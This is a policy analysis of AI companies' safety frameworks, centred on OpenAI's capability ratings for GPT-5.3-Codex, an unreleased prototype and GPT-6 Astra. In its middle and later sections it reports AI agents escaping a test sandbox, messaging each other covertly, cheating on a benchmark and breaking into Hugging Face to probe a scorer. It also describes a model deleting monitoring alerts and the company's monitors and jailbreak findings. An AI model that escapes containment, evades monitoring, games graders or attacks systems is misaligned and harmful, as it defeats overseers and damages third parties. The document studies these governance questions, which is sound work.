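| 60% | 0.40 | 30.00 |

A rule that required better-than-even odds would leave the safeguards off at 40 per cent, for an expected loss of 20 instead of 0.6. Such a rule is the best policy only if both mistakes are equally bad. Even if the safeguards prevented only half of the harm, the break-even chance would still be below 4 per cent.

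No company can put real numbers into this calculation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the company cannot base an estimate of the risk on solid real-world statistics. But the argument needs only a rough judgment that a successful biological attack would be far worse than some wasted computing and some wrongly blocked questions, and that the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is more than negligible. The Opus 4 results support that judgment, but they do not settle how small a chance a company may ignore. Without such a limit, a rule-out standard would cover nearly every model, because testers can never bring the chance to zero. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" lets the company set the limit, which is how it could clear Sonnet 4 on mixed evidence.

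The case for acting early is also practical. Anthropic noted that assessments take longer as models approach a threshold. A company with safeguards ready does not have to choose between holding back a model for months and releasing it unprotected. It can also find faults in its safeguards while the danger is still uncertain. By the time Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had learned of one universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's protections across many questions, through its reward programme. Perrigo reported that the company had fixed the weakness and paid the finder $25,000.

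### Two objections

When a company activates safeguards as a precaution, it does not determine whether its model has crossed the threshold. It does not have to say what evidence would show a crossing, and outsiders get no finding to challenge. The uncertainty can last a long time. OpenAI repeated that it lacked definitive evidence when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and in 2026 it was still "treating" a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as High in biology. Anthropic also described the Opus 4 activation as precautionary in a later account. Google DeepMind did eventually give an answer, though this too was the company's own judgment. Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company's tests showed it had not yet reached the critical level in biology.

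Defenders can reply that if a company has already applied every safeguard that a finding that the model had crossed the threshold would require, further months of testing would do little for that model's safety, and a newer model might replace it before the testing was finished. This reply is convincing for a single model whose safeguards stay in place, but less convincing when the company wants to relax them, or when the next model is slightly more capable and nobody has established where the last one stood relative to the threshold.

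The other objection is that caution required little sacrifice in 2025. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only "moderate compute overhead", and it aimed them narrowly to keep Claude as useful as its rivals. Google DeepMind already had the security that its framework required for the critical level. OpenAI accepted more inconvenience by setting its monitoring to catch as much dangerous material as possible. On a deliberately difficult test set, about a third of what its second-stage monitor flagged was harmless. Still, all three companies were able to release their models. In the invented example, if the loss from needless safeguards rises from 1 unit to 25, the break-even chance rises from about 2 per cent to 33 per cent. A company that would lose a year of sales by acting before the danger is proven has a much stronger reason to demand proof.

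The safeguards were manageable partly because the companies had prepared them in advance. Anthropic began work before Opus 4 was ready, and OpenAI had spent more than a year on its biological safeguards. Anthropic argues that its policy gives it a commercial reason to prepare, since it would lose customers if it had to hold back a model. But Anthropic also considered the burden of safeguards when deciding what its standard required. In its safeguards report, the company acknowledged that one could read the promise to withstand "persistent attempts" at misuse more strictly, but it rejected readings that would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits. It chose to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. King told Axios that Google DeepMind would not launch a model that was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, but none of the three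 releases in 2025 put a company in that position.

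## GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over what a High rating requires

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent in biology. Critics disputed the safeguards rather than the rating, saying that OpenAI had left out one that its framework required for models rated High. OpenAI replied that they had misread the framework.

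### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests. The first is a set of professional-level hacking contests in which the model has to break into a system to find hidden text. The second, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently the model succeeds in attacking web applications that have real flaws. In the third, the Cyber Range, the model has to plan an attack on a simulated network and carry out every step.

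GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its cybersecurity tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had done equally well in the contests and almost as well on CVE-Bench, scoring 87 per cent against 90. The clearest difference was on the Cyber Range, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one eight. OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because nobody defends the simulated networks. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI therefore wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

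OpenAI responded with safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added a monitor that scans prompts and answers, and asked frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Hired testers found six universal jailbreaks against the monitor in 1,375 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk low enough, arguing that jailbreaks were hard to find and that it could detect the people who used them. That judgment is open to question. Both sides agreed that a High rating required safeguards against misuse, but they disagreed about whether it also required safeguards against harmful behavior by the model itself.

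### The disputed passage

A misaligned model acts on aims its developer did not intend. If it also has strong hacking skills, it might break out of its restricted environment or disable the software that monitors it, and it could do so inside the company before any customer had access. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI therefore attached a requirement to High in cybersecurity that it did not attach to High in biology. It presented the rule in a table with separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards.

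| Column | Entry for High in cybersecurity, in outline |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Risk | Attackers could automate and scale up existing attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could leave OpenAI unable to track and limit other risks |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment"; contributions to cyberdefence |

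Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, enough to complete a cyberattack, for example.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, read the table as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model that was High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. The group argued that this broke a California law that had, since January, required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

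The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI did not have a full set of misalignment safeguards ready. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but asynchronously, so it did not check the models' actions as they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, where it must show that its protections are sufficient. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach.

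### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column. Safeguards against misuse address the danger of more attacks. The only risk in the entry that involves a model acting by itself depends on long-range autonomy, so the matching safeguard would naturally depend on it too.

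The Midas Project can point to the safeguards column, where OpenAI wrote no condition about autonomy. OpenAI did limit the requirement there to "large-scale internal deployment", so it could have added an autonomy condition too. Elsewhere, the framework lists a possible response to long-range autonomy, which is a misalignment safeguards report for any autonomous model that is High in any category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the separate requirement under cybersecurity would add little to that.

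The best evidence for the stricter reading is in the framework's appendix on misalignment. It lists several claims OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards are good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires. If a model without autonomy needed no misalignment safeguards, OpenAI would have little reason to list lack of autonomy as a way of meeting the requirement. The appendix makes more sense if every model that is High in cybersecurity needs a safety case, and lack of autonomy can be the main argument in it.

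The text as a whole supports the Midas Project's reading, although a careful reader could have reached OpenAI's conclusion from the risk column alone. In practice, the two readings differ mainly in where they place the burden of proof. The Midas Project's reading sets a rule-out standard, under which OpenAI must show that the model lacks autonomy before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI's reading sets a rule-in standard, under which the safeguards can wait until there is evidence of autonomy. OpenAI thus treated doubt about the model's hacking ability, but not doubt about its autonomy, as a reason for safeguards. It described misuse as the more immediate danger, which may justify working on misuse first but does not explain why the standard of proof should differ for autonomy.

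### How OpenAI tested for autonomy

OpenAI had no reliable test of long-range autonomy and no agreed score for deciding whether a model had it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the company's conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already scored highest on benchmarks of autonomous work.

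Some of the results OpenAI published with the model also make the conclusion look less secure. The company wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model kept an attack going over unreliable connections by repeated trial and error. In another, it set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used the key to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. This is evidence that the model could sometimes get past monitoring, the ability described in the framework's risk column, though not evidence of misalignment, since the model was following instructions to attack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis.

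Other evidence supports OpenAI. The model failed the hardest scenarios on the Cyber Range, and in Irregular's tests it often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a low rate of covert misbehaviour. But Apollo also found that the model had become much better at sabotaging AI research when told to, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested mainly on such limits. Apollo's tasks were short, so they could not show whether such sabotage would succeed over a longer period or under realistic monitoring.

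OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate an attack from beginning to end against a reasonably well-defended target. A model that could do so would already have much of what the framework calls long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. The two abilities differ because an automated attack might be short, and because the definition of autonomy also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it. Still, a company that is unsure whether its model can automate such an attack has weak grounds for confidence that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

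OpenAI has given stronger grounds for a rating in biology. It had treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, but concluded in a March 2026 addition to its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that GPT-5 had not reached the threshold. Its main evidence was a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Among novices with access to AI models, 5.2 per cent completed a series of tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The trial had limits, including that GPT-5 became available partway through, but it measured something close to the ability in question. OpenAI offered no comparable evidence about autonomy.

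In the same system card, OpenAI repeated that misalignment risks arise when cyber capability is combined with abilities such as long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence of such autonomy. It cited TerminalBench again, and added that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown limited coherence and had struggled to keep to a goal when staff used it. Observing a model at work is more informative than a benchmark, but OpenAI made these observations during internal use, where the disputed safeguards were supposed to apply. If the model had been both autonomous and misaligned, the company would have found out only after the safeguards were needed. OpenAI gave much the same reasons for GPT-5.5 in April.

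A better test might not have settled the dispute. In June, METR (2026) estimated that the later GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person about 11 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 40. But the model had cheated on some tasks, and counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats Sol as High in cybersecurity, but its table of contents lists no section on misalignment and internal deployment like those in the three earlier cards.

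By then OpenAI had at least one internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In July, OpenAI reported that this model had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught, and that it had suspended access while it improved the safeguards. OpenAI models also broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that month. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said this answered the question about autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). The intrusion involved later models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February.

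### Interpreting a rule while applying it

In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It stated its "intended meaning" and promised to make this clearer in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't "look ambiguous" to him from the documents. He thought OpenAI was avoiding admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release.

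Outsiders can rely only on the words of a company's commitment, since they cannot check what the company privately intended. Somebody does have to interpret a framework, and the people who wrote it know best what they meant. OpenAI also published its interpretation, which allowed critics to challenge it. OpenAI had a procedure for amending the framework, and the Safety Advisory Group can settle doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model. The framework contains no similar rule for doubts about which safeguards a covered model needs.

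The timing weakens OpenAI's position further. If OpenAI had explained the condition in 2025, before it had a model that was High in cybersecurity, people could have debated the rule without knowing which model it would affect. Instead, it explained the condition in the document announcing the release, when the other reading would have required it to limit its own use of the model or prepare better safeguards first. Even if OpenAI had always read the condition this way, outsiders could not tell whether it had changed its reading to suit the release.

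It would be fairer for a company to apply the stricter plausible reading to the current model and save its clarification for the next one. A drafting mistake might then delay a model that poses little danger. OpenAI could have limited that delay by writing a Safeguards Report for GPT-5.3-Codex and arguing in it that the model lacked autonomy. It would have had to defend its substitute tests in the report, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to decide whether those tests were good enough.

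California has not publicly ruled on the dispute. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Nolan wrote about the subject again in July and mentioned no finding or penalty.

In May, OpenAI named its new *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that California's law requires. The second of the framework's three cyber tiers closely follows the old definition of High, but the framework does not require misalignment safeguards for internal use of a model at that level. The *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the disputed promise, remains in force as the company's own policy. Anyone who made the Midas Project's complaint about a later model would first have to show that the law covers a promise outside the document OpenAI has named.

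## The Hugging Face breach and whether OpenAI's model was Critical

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied some of its private code and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

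Each agent was a single run of a model with access to tools. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released. OpenAI (2026) described the prototype as "even more capable" than Sol when it admitted its part in the breach on 21 July.

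People outside OpenAI soon asked whether the prototype had reached Critical, the level at which the company had promised to halt development. The answer depends on how one reads the definition OpenAI wrote in 2025.

### The definition and the pledge

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools and working "without human intervention", can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working method of using a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second condition is that the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a "high level desired goal".

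For a model at this level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The pledge applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI does not say whether "development" means work on that model alone or also on its successors. Read literally, the pledge also lets OpenAI resume once it has specified the safeguards, though the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

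OpenAI wrote in the same document that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### The dispute in July

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" the prototype had met the Critical criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going further. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought OpenAI owed the public an explanation either way. If the breach did not cross the Critical threshold, he said, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold worked.

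Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought that "a plain reading" of the framework would make the model Critical, because it had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several zero-days. He also gave the best counterargument, which is that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI might say that a model had to demonstrate a more severe exploit, such as one that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system.

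OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. On 28 July OpenAI added that after finishing the review it would take the matter to that committee and to the Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework". The Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's level, so OpenAI appeared to be promising that the threshold question would be considered.

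### Finding flaws in many systems

In July, critics had only OpenAI's first account of the breach. By the end of August, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face had published much more, enough to check the definition of Critical phrase by phrase.

The agents clearly acted "without human intervention". OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Staff set the test and gave some agents far more computing power than customers get, but they did not choose the targets or the steps.

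The group's results are fair evidence of what the model makes possible, even though the definition describes what a model can do and hundreds of copies carried out this attack together. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But OpenAI commits in its framework to testing models with the best available scaffolds, meaning the software that surrounds a model and helps it work, and an attacker with enough computing power could also run many copies.

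"All severity levels" is harder to satisfy. In its August technical report, OpenAI confirmed that the agents had found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, used them to run commands on 41 of its servers, and gained full control of at least one machine. These were serious flaws. On 19 July, agents also broke through the kernel of a machine inside OpenAI, the kind of access Johnston had mentioned, but they did it by adapting a published exploit. The flaw was already public and therefore not a zero-day, so it does not count under this condition. It is also hard to establish "all" from a single break-in, which reveals only the flaws that the attackers happened to need.

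The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" contains several requirements. Hugging Face's systems were real. As for "hardened", OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". But other people's carelessness helped the agents. They began with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and one outside application they took over did not require a login.

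OpenAI does not define "critical systems", but it mentions military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure when describing the risk. Hugging Face is not much like a military or industrial system. However, the agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems, which are part of that infrastructure.

The case for Critical is weakest on the word "many." OpenAI described zero-days in two places, Hugging Face's software and a commercial product that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. The agents also got into accounts on four other services, but they used exposed credentials, not new flaws. Someone might count the commercial product more than once because other companies also run it, but the framework gives no method of counting.

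The public facts don't show whether the prototype met this condition. OpenAI's framework treats any one measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, and the same reasoning applies to a week of hacking that nobody planned as a test of the threshold.

### Carrying out a novel attack

The other condition is easier to meet because it does not require many systems, critical systems or every level of severity. The argument is mostly about the word "novel".

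In its description of the risk, OpenAI's framework gives as examples of novel operations those that use new zero-days or new methods of command-and-control, which is how attackers send instructions to machines they have taken over. The attack on Hugging Face was novel by those examples, because it used zero-days and the agents built their own system for controlling the company's servers. OpenAI also called it the "first known case" of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

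The same technical report also contains evidence for the other side. OpenAI compared the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by human groups and wrote that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". If a "strategy" means the overall plan, the agents' plan to get in, gain more privileges and spread to other machines was familiar. The framework's examples favour the broader reading, under which a new flaw is enough, but this narrower reading is not absurd.

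The attack was "end-to-end" in the sense that the agents found a way in and then extended their access without help. In less than 13 hours they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control in several. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked for ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of starting to communicate. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating. It was still a successful intrusion, and the definition does not depend on whether the attacker's reasons were sound.

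The remaining phrase concerns how much guidance the model had. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR outlined the instructions. Each agent had to attack a particular piece of software through one specified flaw, and would fail if it used another route. These instructions were narrower than a "high level desired goal", but they did not help with the attack on Hugging Face. The agents chose that target and worked out the method themselves, against the rules of the test.

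Either condition is enough, so this is the stronger ground for calling the prototype Critical. OpenAI could reasonably dispute the meaning of "novel". But a rule-out standard would have required OpenAI to show that the prototype was below the threshold, which would have been much harder.

### The rating of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had already treated one of the two models, Sol, as High in its July system card. On 7 August, after the breach, it said it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High and not Critical.

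The breach gives little reason to overturn the rating for Sol. One Sol agent repeated an exploit that the prototype's agents had already used, which is much easier than discovering it. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data, in one case using a credential that another agent had posted for the group.

Sol's level does not establish the prototype's level either. The technical report describes the two as similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the prototype to be very persistent and to work with other agents, and those qualities made the attack possible. The phrase "previous models" on 7 August might have included the prototype, but OpenAI did not name it or offer any assessment of it.

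The breach also shows how a test score can mislead, because the prototype's ExploitGym results alone would have left out the most important evidence of what it could do. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent that gave up on one of them and helped to break into a real company would have recorded a failure on the test.

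### No published determination

OpenAI's 37-page technical report covers the intrusion, its causes and the company's planned repairs, but gives no capability rating for the prototype. OpenAI wrote that its investigation and repairs had gone through its usual safety governance, and it described the Safety Advisory Group's job of assessing models. It did not report what the group had concluded about the prototype, or whether anyone had asked the group to rate it.

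The summary OpenAI published the same day has the same gap. It includes a remark that models in the class of the forthcoming Astra, which was not involved in the breach, "may have cyber-critical capabilities". OpenAI published no comparable judgment about the model that broke into Hugging Face.

METR could not settle whether the model was Critical. Its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment, but none was about capability thresholds. The investigators also could not run the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers no longer had access.

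Two later statements come closer to answering whether the prototype was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which is consistent with OpenAI never having assessed the prototype. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, which it was still updating on 29 September, OpenAI (2026) called Astra its "first model to reach" Critical in cybersecurity. Taken literally, this means that the prototype had not reached it. But the sentence introduces a different product, and OpenAI may have been thinking only of models it releases. OpenAI gave no reasons concerning the prototype, so the sentence is a poor substitute for a determination about it.

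On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, used material left behind by the earlier activity to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report gives no level for that model or for the prototype.

### What became of the pledge to halt

Without a determination, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, broke it, or never came under it.

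By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the jobs using the prototype's family of models and locked down their weights. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. For the prototype, these steps were at least as strict as the pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models intended for release.

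But OpenAI took these steps in response to an incident, not because it had found that a model was Critical, so it was free to decide how much work to stop and the conditions for resuming it. The steps also came late. If the prototype was Critical in the second week of July, it had presumably been close to that level for some time.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the package software in their test environment. An alert the next day led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered the break-in. They rebuilt the software, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again.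 OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have acted earlier on some of these signs. Each sign was also evidence of what the model could do, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention reassessing the model's capability level at any of these points.

The *Preparedness Framework* partly explains why. Critical is supposed to bind OpenAI during development, but most of the testing rules concern deployment. OpenAI must run its standard tests before it deploys a model the framework covers. The framework can cover important agents used only inside the company, and OpenAI may choose to include a model earlier if its forecasts justify it. A prototype used by only a few researchers could escape a formal rating unless somebody decided it needed one. OpenAI has also only promised to publish results for "major deployments", so it could have privately rated the prototype Critical without breaking that promise.

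OpenAI had a good reason to delay rating the model in July, but that reason is less persuasive for the months that followed. The company might say that its staff had more urgent work, and that rating a model it has switched off would do nothing for safety. But it moved the weights to restricted storage, and its reports do not mention deleting them, so it could presumably use the model again. METR did not investigate whether the prototype might have influenced later products, for example by generating training data for them. If OpenAI explained its rating, outsiders would also learn how it interprets "many", "all severity levels" and "novel", which they need to know to check its ratings of other models.

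OpenAI could still decide whether the prototype was Critical by using the transcripts, or by running it again under tighter controls. But the definition may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework. If OpenAI replaces the 2025 wording first, it will have no practical need to decide whether the prototype met it.

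## GPT-6 Astra: what happened when OpenAI declared a model Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September it determined that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had never declared a model Critical before, so Astra was the first clear test of its promise to halt development at that level. Over those four weeks the company paused a good deal of work on Astra, but some work continued throughout.

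### From doubt to release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release. OpenAI did not suggest that it might cancel the release, and on 10 August Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that it would still release Astra eventually.

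Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it scores.

| Date | OpenAI's position on Astra | Work on Astra and later versions |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | None published | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Pause for any activity that does not meet new security controls |
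| 18 August | May be Critical | Many workloads still on hold, including the largest planned training run; other training continues |
| 28 August | Unchanged | Large training run restarts |
| 1 September | Critical | Some small experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Critical | Public release |

The two-week pause is the best known of these steps, but OpenAI attributes it to the Hugging Face breach, not to its finding about Astra. If the pause began soon after OpenAI discovered the breach on 20 July, it had ended or nearly ended by 7 August. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI responds to a model that may be Critical.

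### The evidence for the determination

OpenAI had retired two of the tests it used for High ratings, the hacking contests and CVE-Bench, because its models had become too good at them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the replacements. One is ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code, the patch that fixed it and debugging tools, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

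The scoring is generous because a model gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one complete success for full marks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, adds that the test does not measure whether a model can find its own way into a fully deployed browser. OpenAI also suspected that Astra's training data might have included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead.

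OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

The Critical threshold concerns attacks that a model develops for itself, but both versions of ExploitBench start from a known flaw, so the expert assessments are better evidence. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and set it to work in a laboratory on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of the browser's protections, but the specialists found that their copy lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra adapted its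 attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, the outside security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found a similar jump in ability but drew a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in a common database system, a browser and a mobile device. But the model solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The browser test ran with a main layer of protection switched off.

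This difference matters because the rating depends on attacks against hardened targets. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and more than a day to attack the browser, which may explain why it succeeded there. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details while the makers fixed their products.

OpenAI also described the threshold more loosely than it had defined it. It wrote that Astra could exploit new flaws "across many well-protected systems", leaving out the requirements that the systems be critical and that the exploits be of all severity levels. Its expert assessments covered two targets. In a further internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software, at least nine of them through zero-days, while Sol broke into one. OpenAI again left "many" undefined, and it did not state which of the threshold's two conditions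 Astra had met. A strict reader could object to the rating, but the evidence for it is strong, and wrongly rating a model Critical would lead only to unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI has not publicly applied this looser reading to the July prototype.

The company took 25 days to move from doubt to a positive finding. It still described Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary.

### What OpenAI changed

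From 7 August, Astra could run only in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and stopped any work that did not yet meet the new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a "significant number" of workloads had yet to move to the stricter environments, and that safety and alignment research would move first.

The company also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. It had previously concentrated on staff use and its most advanced training runs, so some activity had gone unmonitored. Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine its reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that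 the alert is false, which is a rule-out standard applied to a single run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Astra had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely to write code. OpenAI wrote that its framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously", accepting that Astra met both conditions for them. In February, the company had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need such safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy.

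Public users received a restricted version of the model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that full cyber access went first to a small group that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not name the organisations. It planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted security workers. When asked to write code demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks under its ordinary settings and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. Much of the protection against misuse therefore depends on how well OpenAI chooses and supervises the people it trusts.

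### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge to halt

OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified Critical-standard safeguards, but it did not halt development of Astra. A spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", but the company's written accounts refer only to "certain" training. On 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation was running because it met the new requirements, and OpenAI was using smaller training runs to test its safeguards. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work or releases but neither was stopping.

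Whether this broke the promise depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical, the company had no remaining reason to halt, because it announced the same day that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

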